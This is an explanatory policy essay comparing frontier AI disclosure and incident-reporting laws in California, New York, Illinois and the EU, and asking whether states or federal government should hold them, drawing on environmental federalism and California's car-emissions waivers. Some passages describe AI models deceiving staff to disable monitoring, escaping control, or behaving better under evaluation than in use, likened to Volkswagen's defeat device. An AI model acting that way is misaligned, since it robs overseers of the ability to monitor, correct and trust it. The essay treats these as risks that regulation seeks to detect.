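# Which level of government should hold frontier AI disclosure duties

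## What are frontier AI disclosure duties, and who imposes them now?

Frontier AI disclosure duties legally require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish how they guard against catastrophic harm, describe each new model they release, and report serious incidents to a public authority. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all enacted such duties. The United States Congress is debating whether to take them over, and international bodies run voluntary versions. It is still an open question which level of government should hold these duties, and the answer may differ by duty.

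Suppose a thief gets into a developer's servers and copies the weights of its best model, which are the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Anyone with enough hardware could then use those weights to run the model. In all three American states, but not in the European Union, whom the developer must tell, how fast, and what the public will learn depend on whether the theft has injured or killed anyone yet.

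### Which companies the duties cover

A frontier model, loosely, is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of capability. Legal definitions need something measurable, so the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. New York and Illinois adopted the same figure. Compute is a crude stand-in for capability, since a well-designed model can do more with less, but a company can usually tell before training starts whether its model will exceed the threshold. California's Department of Technology must reassess the definition every year and consider, among other things, whether companies can tell in advance if they will be covered.

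Within this group, the three states single out the "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the heavier duties and the main fines fall on these companies. A smaller frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident, but the penalty clauses for failing to report cover only large developers.

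The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and it sets no revenue threshold. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that deals with the most advanced models, wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these rules. They also warned that hundreds of models might cross the compute threshold within a few years, and urged the European Commission to update it.

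The rules also cover different dangers. The three states define a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision; or a model's escape from control. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would fall outside the definition. The European Union's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* defines systemic risk to include large-scale effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

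### What each duty is for

A large frontier developer's first duty is to publish a frontier AI framework on its website explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the capability thresholds that would signal danger, the protection of unreleased weights, the use of outside evaluators and the response to incidents. The developer must review the framework yearly and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. California's legislators noted that the major companies already published such documents voluntarily, but unevenly. The statute adds a sanction for large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks. But each company decides what to promise, so a vaguely worded framework gives the state less to enforce. New York's wording is slightly stricter. The New York State Senate's *An Act to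 amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the current text of the state's RAISE Act, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while SB 53 requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the day of its release. Every report must state basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Companies can use the model cards and system cards they already publish if these contain the required information. Customers, researchers and journalists can use the report to compare what a company found with what it promised in its framework. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive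 details from the report and the framework, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

Developers have to produce a transparency report only when they release a model to third parties, so a model used only in-house produces none. The states fill that gap with a confidential filing. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends a state office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California the developer specifies that alternative schedule, and in New York the state office has to agree to it. The filing is meant to give early warning about systems the public cannot see, including the possibility that a model gets around its developer's oversight. The clause that creates the filing covers only assessments a developer has made and does not itself require the developer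 to make one.

Critical safety incident reports are confidential too. All three states recognise the same four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of model weights, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

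The reader is an official who may need to act. The report is short and contains the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a plain statement of what happened.

The duties described so far rely on the company's own statements. Illinois is the only state that adds an outside check. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's publication and risk-management section. The Act does not require the auditor to test the model or to judge whether a framework the company followed was any good.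 Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state, which has no clear right under the Act to demand the full report.

New York's bill as introduced would also have required third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but legislators removed the requirement before passage. New York and Illinois both impose a registration duty that California lacks. Large developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts and pay a proportionate share of the state's cost of running the law.

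Under European law, the regulator receives more information than the public. A company that signs the Code gives the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. Before putting a model on the market, the company must also prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, which is more than any American state receives. Signatories publish summaries of the two documents only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They also let independent evaluators examine the model itself, with free access to its most capable versions, including those with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is comparable to one already considered safe.

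### The four regimes compared

California's disclosure duties were the first in the United States. Most have been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed them on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The changes brought the law close to California's and set it to take effect on 1 January 2027.

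The enacted text of the Illinois law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learn enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Some commentators give the deadline as 15 days, which is California's figure. The law was signed on 6 July 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported from Chicago that day in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the date as 7 July, which appears to be an error. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later.

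The binding duties in *Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act include reporting incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines in days. Companies that don't join the Code must still report incidents, but they aren't bound by its deadlines. The obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported that the AI Office would be able to enforce the rules one year after that date for new models and two years after it for existing ones.

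| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations (a presumption) |
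| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | None |
| What the public can read | Framework; transparency report | Framework; transparency report; list of registered developers | Framework; transparency report; list of registered developers; audit summary and redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary |
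| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent risk | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm |
| Recipient of the standard incident report | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
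| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones |

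The penalties differ much more than the duties do. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act ties the maximum fine to a company's turnover. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

### One theft under four sets of rules

If the weights in the earlier example were stolen on a date in 2027 when all four regimes are in force, and the thief had not yet used them, none of the three state laws would require a report. Their definitions cover theft of weights only when it leads to death or bodily injury. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, might still require a notice. A signatory of the EU Code would have five days to report after becoming aware that its model was involved, because the Code treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. So the AI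 Office in Brussels could learn of a theft at a San Francisco laboratory while the California office that handles AI incidents had no legal claim to hear of it. This is a considerable gap in the state laws, because a warning would be most useful between the theft and the first injury.

If the thief then uses the model to attack a hospital's computers and a patient dies, every regime applies. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours to report, starting from a reasonable belief. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, which is arguably a later starting point. The Code sets a ten-day limit for the death, separate from the five-day limit for the breach, and the limit falls to two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. If more patients are in imminent danger, all three states cut the time to 24 hours. That urgent warning goes to whichever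 authority is appropriate to the emergency, which may well be the police. Illinois requires it in addition to the 72-hour report. The California and New York texts make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the urgent one, which leaves some doubt about whether a company that has called the police must also file with the state office.

A developer can comply with all of these rules by working to the shortest deadline and reporting to everyone, but it cannot send everyone the same report. The states require only a few lines and allow later amendments without requiring them. The Code requires an initial report covering the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the company's response. It then requires an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolution. New York could move in that direction, since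 its office has the power to consider rules on information after an incident.

The pattern reverses if, instead of a theft, the developer discovers that a model has been deceiving its staff to switch off the monitoring of its work. If the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, all three states require a report even though nobody is hurt. Under the Code, the episode would probably count as a "near miss", which signatories track but need not report by a fixed date, because the Code's four timed categories all involve actual harm, disruption or a security breach. That would change if the model had also copied its weights out or breached some other system. *Recital 115* of the European Union's AI Act extends incident reporting to a model's development as well as its use, but it too requires that the model has caused a serious incident. A regulator who relied on only one side's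 definitions would therefore miss some incidents that are reported to the other.

The public learns very little from the incident reports themselves. All three states exempt them from their public-records laws, and reports to the AI Office fall under the AI Act's confidentiality rules. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated incidents from January 2027. New York's first summary is due in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029. Because so few companies are covered, officials may have to leave a good deal out of these summaries to keep a company's identity hidden. The California Legislature found that publishing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This secrecy means that publication and incident reporting serve almost entirely separate audiences, and a government could take over one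 without the other.

### Where federal law would fit

No federal statute yet imposes equivalent duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a client briefing from the week of the Illinois signing, described the three state laws as "essentially a national framework" created without federal action. Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, the Daily Herald reported. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from the same month, would set national disclosure and audit rules.

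If Congress legislates, its law may displace state laws, an effect called preemption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also explicitly reserve a subject for federal law.

A federal floor is a minimum requirement that states may make stricter. If Congress set a floor requiring incident reports within five days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but a developer that took the full 15 days California allows would break federal law.

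A federal ceiling limits how strict state rules can be. With a five-day ceiling, New York would have to give up its 72-hour deadline, and if the ceiling also covered audits, Illinois could lose its audit requirement.

The state laws already allow federal law to replace some or all of their requirements. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. California and New York also let their state offices designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own. A developer that follows the designated rule satisfies the state's reporting requirement, though New York still requires a copy of each report when it goes to the federal authorities. In the Illinois General Assembly's version, compliance with a designated federal rule can replace compliance with the whole Act, but only if that rule also requires independent audits.

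The states have been less accommodating towards their own cities. California's SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois bars local governments from regulating frontier models.

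## What makes one level of government a better fit than another?

Economists and legal scholars have debated this question for half a century, mostly in relation to taxes, public services and pollution. Many start from the decentralisation theorem, which the economist Wallace Oates published in 1972. As Koethenbuerger restates it, the lower level of government should have the job if centralising saves no money and no effects cross borders. People in different places want different things and face different costs, and a local government can fit its rules to them. The theorem assumes that a central government would set one rule for everybody.

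A uniform national standard can be much more expensive in some places than in others, as the limit on arsenic in drinking water shows. In 2000 the US Environmental Protection Agency moved to cut the permitted level by 80 percent everywhere, for a very small reduction in health risk nationally. Oates, in *Environmental Federalism*, put the yearly cost per household at under $1 in a large water district like New York City's and over $300 in very small rural ones.

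The answer changes when harm travels. Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, separated three cases, writing Qᵢ for environmental quality in place i, eᵢ for the pollution emitted there and E for the national total:

- Qᵢ = g(eᵢ). Quality depends only on local emissions, as with drinking water, so the local government should set the standard.
- Qᵢ = f(E). Only the total matters, as with carbon dioxide. No local government controls its own environment, so the centre has to act.
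- Qᵢ = h(e₁, …, eₙ). Quality depends on who emits and where the pollution goes, as with acid rain. Central action can help, but a uniform national standard is usually not the efficient kind.

Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, summarized the advice as a rule of thumb: give the job to the lowest level of government whose territory contains both the benefits and the costs. The legal scholars Henry Butler and Jonathan Macey made a similar argument about pollution in 1996. Under their "matching principle," how far the harm spreads should determine which level of government regulates it.

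Frontier AI risk seems most similar to the risk from carbon dioxide emissions, because the harm can occur far from its source. A stolen model can do the same damage wherever its developer is based, and a state that regulates a developer lightly keeps the jobs and tax revenue while most of the people at risk live elsewhere. The matching principle assigns a problem to the government whose territory covers its effects. Taken literally, it would assign disclosure duties to a world authority rather than the federal government, but the international versions of these duties are voluntary. The principle therefore identifies which government would have the right incentives, but that government may not be able to act.

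Disclosure also lacks the local variation that makes decentralisation attractive in Oates's theory. A frontier AI framework is as useful to a reader in Albany as to one in Sacramento, so a uniform rule loses very little. The case for state duties therefore has to rest on something else, possibly the risk that the national government will do nothing. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*, observe that states may step in when gridlock makes national action implausible, sometimes hoping to force it.

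### Would states undercut one another?

A common argument for federal rules is that states will relax their own to attract employers, until every state has weaker rules than its residents want. This "race to the bottom" is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state gains by relaxing its rules whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if none had.

The law professor Richard Revesz has disputed this since 1992. In *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (1997), he compares states competing for factories to sellers of the right to locate there, and argues that competition between sellers is normally good. He then turns to a model by Oates and Robert Schwab in which states compete for mobile capital. In that model, a state relaxes its pollution rule only until the extra wages no longer outweigh the harm to residents, which is also the best outcome for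 society.

Revesz accepts that real states may depart from the model, but argues that they can err in either direction. A firm with market power can get a state to adopt a rule that is too lax, while a state with market power can impose one that is too strict, which would call for a federal ceiling instead of a floor. *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997) argues that federal rules would not end the competition, because a state that can no longer offer lax pollution rules offers lax worker-safety rules instead.

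The evidence from pollution mostly favours Revesz. In the 1980s the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities back to the states. Oates, who called the theory inconclusive, reviewed three studies covering the period, none of which found a race to the bottom. In one, Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet found that states spent more on pollution control when their neighbours were strict and did not spend less when their neighbours were lax. But federal air-quality standards stayed in force throughout, so these studies are better evidence about competition above a federal floor than without one.

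AI disclosure complicates the comparison because harm from AI can cross state lines, which the Oates–Schwab model leaves out. Revesz agrees that such harm is a compelling reason for federal action when states cannot strike a bargain among themselves. A race to the bottom also requires that companies can escape a rule by moving, but New York's duties cover models deployed in the state, so a developer cannot avoid them by moving its head office. A large state might even demand too much if its residents own few of a developer's shares and hold few of its jobs, because outsiders would bear most of the cost.

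Revesz also warned that a national law can miss the problem that justified it. The Clean Air Act limited pollution in each area's air, which gave states a reason to encourage taller chimneys that carried the pollution into neighboring states. The United States had two chimneys higher than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. A national AI law could go wrong in a similar way if it required reports on released models and displaced state filings on models used only in-house.

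### What can states learn by going first?

States can try out a rule before Congress risks it on the whole country. Oates doubts that the United States would have adopted its successful national market in sulphur emissions in 1990 without earlier state and local trading schemes, which had shown both that trading worked and where the designs went wrong.

The AI laws are less useful as experiments, because a developer covered by both California's and New York's laws can publish one framework for both, so nobody can compare its conduct under each law. The Illinois audit should be more informative, because anyone will be able to read the summaries and judge whether auditors found anything that the company's own reports left out.

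Fu and Phillips-Robins take a middle position between state and federal regulation. They regard model development as a national market, with high up-front costs, similar products and a low cost of serving each extra customer, and they see transparency rules as a natural starting point for federal regulation. Writing in September 2025, they added that state experiments might still be valuable in the near term.

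### Illustration 1: what three regimes cost a developer

In this invented example, a developer spends 100 on its first filing. Filing with another regime costs 5 if the rules match, for checking and sending, and 40 if they conflict, because staff have to gather different facts and write a different document.

| | Calculation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One regime | 100 | 100 |
| Three matching regimes | 100 + 5 + 5 | 110 |
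| Three conflicting regimes | 100 + 40 + 40 | 180 |

At these prices, a developer could file with 17 matching regimes for the cost of filing with three conflicting ones. Differences between regimes matter much more than the number of regimes, so the strength of a complaint about "fifty state laws" depends on the evidence that those laws would differ.

Terry Dinan and Natalie Tawil, economists at the Congressional Budget Office, made the same distinction for physical products in *Federalism and Environmental Protection* (1997). They argued that the need for a shared standard is strongest where a rule changes the design of a product sold in many states, as with car exhausts. A document is cheaper to vary than an exhaust system, which suggests that the true figure for a conflicting disclosure rule may often be well below 40. It would be far higher if a developer could obey one law only by breaking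 another.

The extra 35 may also have some benefit. The Illinois audit will cost developers much more than filing another copy of a form, but it adds an outside check. Reporting the same facts in two different templates adds cost without providing any new information.

### Illustration 2: three regimes as insurance

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that overlapping regulators may not be wasteful, even if they look it. He borrowed the idea from engineers, who build reliable machines out of unreliable parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) quotes his claim that adding parts arithmetically raises reliability geometrically. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reproduces a passage in which he argues that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its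 own errors.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of three regimes works with probability 0.6, meaning that its office receives a warning, understands it and acts. If their failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so at least one works with probability 0.936. Most of the gain comes from the second regime, which raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.84, while the third adds less than 0.1.

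The independence of the three state AI offices is doubtful, though. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, warned in a passage quoted by Farnam Street that parts designed to be independent may not be so in fact. All three offices rely on the same company to notice and report an incident, and their laws have the same gap for stolen weights that have not yet hurt anyone.

Suppose a shared cause like these defeats all three regimes one time in five. For each regime to keep its overall 0.6 probability of working, it must work with probability 0.75 the rest of the time. The chance that at least one works is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.25³), or about 0.79. Adding more regimes with the same weakness cannot raise this chance above 0.8. If the three always fail together, the chance is 0.6, the same as with one regime.

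Officials may also make less effort if they expect another office to catch the problem. Early work on redundancy left this out because it treated each agency's behaviour as fixed. Ting (2003) set out to fill that gap in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*. The effect would have to be severe to cancel the benefit of redundancy. On the figures above, three independent offices would do worse than one only if each office's chance of working fell from 0.6 to below about 0.26.

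The two illustrations show a tradeoff. Laws that differ cost more to comply with than matching laws, but they catch different incidents and so tend not to fail together. The EU Code and the state laws catch different incidents, so the EU Code is a better backup for California's law than New York's law is. A common reporting form with different filing triggers would keep much of that protection at close to the cost of matching laws.

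### Do the duties need the same answer?

Dinan and Tawil considered separately which level of government should set the standard for a pollutant, which should choose the method of meeting it and which should pay for the research. Center for Progressive Reform's *How to Improve Allocations of Regulatory Authority* adds that centralisation, overlap and coordination are separate choices, so two offices can hold the same power and still coordinate how they use it.

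Publication is the easiest duty to assign to a level of government. Once a framework is online, another person can read it at no extra cost and without reducing anyone else's access. Dinan and Tawil found that research results have the same property and concluded that a single state would spend too little on them because it would count only the benefits to its own residents. Disclosure largely avoids that problem because the developer pays for the document. One government with enough leverage can make the framework available to readers everywhere, so a second law requiring the same text is useful mainly as a backup if the first is unenforced or no longer in force.

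A confidential report is of little use unless the recipient can understand it and keep it secret. Each extra recipient adds an office that might act on the report but might also leak it. Understanding the report takes scarce expertise, which favours pooling. Revesz, though sceptical of federal rules, thought economies of scale were most plausible in assessing risks and saw little reason for every state to repeat that work. Esty (1996), in *Revitalizing Environmental Federalism*, feared that wholesale decentralisation would weaken the science behind policy. But capacity can change, and Peter Swire pointed out in the 1990s that many states had built large and sophisticated environmental agencies.

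For AI, Fu and Phillips-Robins expect federal agencies to attract technical staff far more easily than states, and they think central expertise is most clearly needed for national security risks. But if an attack shuts down a hospital, state and local responders there need the warning quickly, even if a federal analyst can better explain how the model caused it.

Audits depend on technical rules about what the auditor may see, what counts as compliance and who is independent enough to judge it. If governments set conflicting rules, auditors might have to repeat skilled work, which would cost more than filling in another form. This favours a single set of rules, though several governments could enforce it by relying on the same audit report.

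Officials with expertise and low costs may still use their powers badly. Tommasi and Weinschelbaum model a trade-off in which a central government considers effects across borders, but citizens can hold local governments to account more easily. Secrecy weakens that local advantage for incident reports, because voters cannot judge how an office handled a warning they never hear about. Revesz doubts that federal politics is naturally better protected from industry than state politics. A few companies with a great deal at stake can outweigh millions of citizens who each have a little at stake, both in Washington and in state capitals.

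Fu and Phillips-Robins worry that a single regulator could become a bottleneck that holds back new technology. It could also lose its budget or political support, and if federal law had displaced the state duties, there would be nothing to fall back on.

Taken together, these arguments leave five tests for each duty, and theory alone cannot settle any of them:

- **Reach.** Can the government bind the developers that matter, and do its own people bear enough of the risks and costs to weigh both?
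- **Cost of divergence.** How much work does another regime add, and does the difference produce any useful information or protection?
- **Capacity.** Can the office that receives a report or audit understand it, protect it and act on it in time?
- **Durability.** Would the duty survive a change of government, a budget cut or a lawsuit?
- **Accountability.** Who can find out whether officials did their job, and what can those people do if they did not?

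## What does California's authority over car emissions show?

The federal government and California have shared power over car emissions for almost sixty years. Since 1967 federal law has barred every other state from writing its own exhaust standards for new cars, and since 1977 those states have been able to adopt California's standards unchanged. Car makers therefore face at most two sets of rules. The arrangement has kept the cost of differing rules low and put a capable agency in charge of the stricter set, but it has proved much less durable than it looked in its first forty years.

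### How Congress settled on two standards

California ordered its health department in 1959 to set limits on car exhaust, and in the 1960s it developed the country's first vehicle emissions standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). Car makers opposed regulation and, after losing, argued that California was a special case that neither the federal government nor other states needed to follow, as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount. When New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own rules, the industry asked for national standards instead.

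Congress authorised federal standards in 1965 without displacing state ones. By 1967 several more states were preparing to act, and the manufacturers told Congress that they needed a single rule. Legislators accepted that car makers have to settle a design long before production and save money by building many cars of the same kind. Early proposals would have overridden all fifty states, according to the National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources*. California's members of Congress won an exception by arguing that the state's air was unusually bad and that the country could learn from its experiments. A Senate report concluded that the industry could keep its costs down if it faced "only one potential variation".

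The exception covers any state that had adopted exhaust standards before 30 March 1966. It does not mention California by name, but California was the only state that qualified.

### The waiver test and the copying rule

To use the exception, California asks the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver under section 209 of the Clean Air Act. The state must first determine that its standards are, "in the aggregate", at least as protective as the federal ones. The EPA then invites comments, holds a hearing and must grant the waiver unless it finds one of three things:

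- California's determination was arbitrary and capricious;
- the state does not need its own standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions";
- the standards or their enforcement procedures are inconsistent with the part of the Act that governs federal standards, which takes account of feasibility, cost and the time manufacturers need.

The test favours California. The 1967 version compared each state standard with its federal equivalent. In 1977 Congress switched to comparing the standards as a whole, because a tighter limit on one pollutant can require a looser limit on another and it wanted California to decide that trade-off. The House committee wrote that the EPA should refuse a waiver only on "clear and compelling evidence" that the state had acted unreasonably.

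Congress also allowed other states to adopt California's standards in 1977, when many states were missing federal deadlines for clean air. Section 177 of the Clean Air Act, *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas*, lets a state with an approved clean-air plan adopt standards "identical" to those for which California has a waiver. Both states must adopt the standards at least two years before the model year begins. The copying state does not need the EPA's approval to adopt them. In 1990 Congress banned any state action that would force manufacturers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the California car and the federal one.

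The number of rules therefore stays at two however many states join, while the share of the market under the stricter rule can grow. The EPA has granted California more than 100 waivers and related authorisations. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. The Congressional Research Service reported that, together with California, they accounted for 39.7 percent of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles and 25.4 percent of heavy ones. The California Air Resources Board's *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards* (2021) puts California's own share of light-vehicle sales at 11 percent, so most of the standards' reach comes from the states that adopted them. Those states joined gradually, with New York starting with 1993 models and Massachusetts with 1995 models.

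### The "California effect" and iterative federalism

The political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up* to describe how strict rules in a large, rich jurisdiction can raise standards elsewhere, the reverse of a race to the bottom. The first federal car emissions standards, for example, borrowed heavily from California's. In 1988 California required new cars to carry devices that diagnose faults in their emissions controls, and Congress did the same for the whole country two years later. Both examples appear in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a September 2026 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on the latest dispute over waivers.

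Regulatory spillover can happen because firms apply one rule everywhere or because other legislatures copy it. In the car case, much of it came from copying. If manufacturers had found it cheapest to build every car to California's standard, Congress would have had little reason in 1990 to protect them from a third design. The committee that wrote the ban on a third design still distinguished a California vehicle from a "49-state Federal vehicle". The original California effect is therefore weaker evidence of companies choosing to apply one state's rule nationwide than its name suggests.

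The legal scholar Ann Carlson gave a different account in a 2009 article, *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change*. The article argues that the most important state climate policies came from repeated moves by both the state and federal governments. Congress had singled out California as a special regulator, which limited the number of state experiments but still allowed some. California would tighten a standard, the EPA would review it, other states would copy it, and the federal standard might later catch up.

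Economists have found that a stricter state rule can raise emissions in other states when the federal government regulates the same quantity. Suppose federal law requires a manufacturer's cars to average 300 grams of carbon dioxide a mile nationally, and states that account for half its sales require 250. The manufacturer can then sell cars averaging 350 grams in the other states and still meet the federal rule. In a 2012 simulation of California's greenhouse gas limits and the national fuel economy standard, Lawrence Goulder, Mark Jacobsen and Arthur van Benthem found that dirtier cars elsewhere would offset most of the reductions from new cars in the states that adopted the limits. Disclosure rules don't have this problem, because filing a detailed report in California does not entitle a developer to file a vaguer one elsewhere.

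Ohio and other states have argued that Congress may not give California a sovereign power that it denies to other states. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2024.

### The second regulator and Volkswagen

The Air Resources Board, which writes and enforces California's standards, employs well over a thousand people and has its own test laboratories. The California State Budget's *3900 Air Resources Board* put spending on its programme for vehicles and other mobile sources at $434.5 million for 2014–15, up from $221.4 million two years earlier, although some of that money subsidised cleaner vehicles. Manufacturers cannot sell a new model in California until the Board certifies it, and the EPA has the same role nationally.

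This capacity helped expose Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with a "defeat device", software that detected official tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. In 2014, West Virginia University engineers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, published road measurements showing that two Volkswagen models were far over the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them. The Board tested repaired cars and found they still polluted too much. The Board and the EPA then refused to approve the 2016 diesels until the company explained the results, and Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015.

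The Volkswagen case is good evidence that a second expert regulator is worth having, since the Board did much of the testing that ruled out an innocent explanation. It is weaker evidence that one regulator will catch what another misses, because both regulators certified the cars, relied on laboratory tests that the software could recognise, and missed the cheating for about five years. Outsiders found the first signs of it with a different test, and the Board then followed up with its laboratory and its power to withhold approval.

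For AI, this is mainly relevant to outside verification. Volkswagen's paperwork was in order, so a second office reading it would have found nothing wrong. The closest AI equivalent would be a model that behaves better under evaluation than in ordinary use. The Illinois audit could easily miss such a model because the auditor doesn't have to test it. The EU Code's evaluators would have a better chance of catching it.

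### How secure is the arrangement?

For four decades the EPA never refused California a waiver outright. Since then the state's authority has changed with the party in power.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2008 | The EPA refuses a waiver for California's first greenhouse gas limits on cars, its only outright refusal |
| 2009 | The EPA, under a new president, grants that waiver |
| 2019 | The EPA withdraws parts of a 2013 waiver, covering greenhouse gases and zero-emission cars |
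| 2022 | The EPA restores the withdrawn parts |
| June 2025 | Congress and the president cancel three waivers for cars and trucks |
| June–July 2026 | The EPA sends Congress six more waivers for possible repeal |
| September 2026 | A federal judge blocks the EPA's action on four of the six |

The EPA later reversed the decisions of 2008 and 2019, but Congress's 2025 resolutions are harder to undo. They relied on the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress cancel an agency's rule with a simple majority in the Senate, instead of the 60 votes that most legislation needs there. The agency then may not issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

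The Act applies only to rules of general applicability, and the EPA had always said that a waiver was a decision on one state's request. In February 2025 the agency relabelled three waivers as rules and sent them to Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which is Congress's auditor, and the Senate parliamentarian both concluded that the waivers were not subject to the Act. The Senate adopted a procedural ruling that let it go ahead, then narrowly passed resolutions overturning the waivers. One resolution ended California's authority to ban sales of new petrol cars from 2035.

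California and ten other states sued on 12 June 2025, the day President Trump signed the resolutions. They argue that the EPA's relabelling was unlawful and that the resolutions violate the separation of powers and federalism (Climate Litigation Database, *California v. United States*). At a hearing in February 2026, the judge suggested that the states' argument was legally untested, but also that there had been "some irregularity" in Congress's process (Vadum 2026, *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*). In July an appeals court allowed groups representing car makers and dealers to join the case, which was still pending in early November.

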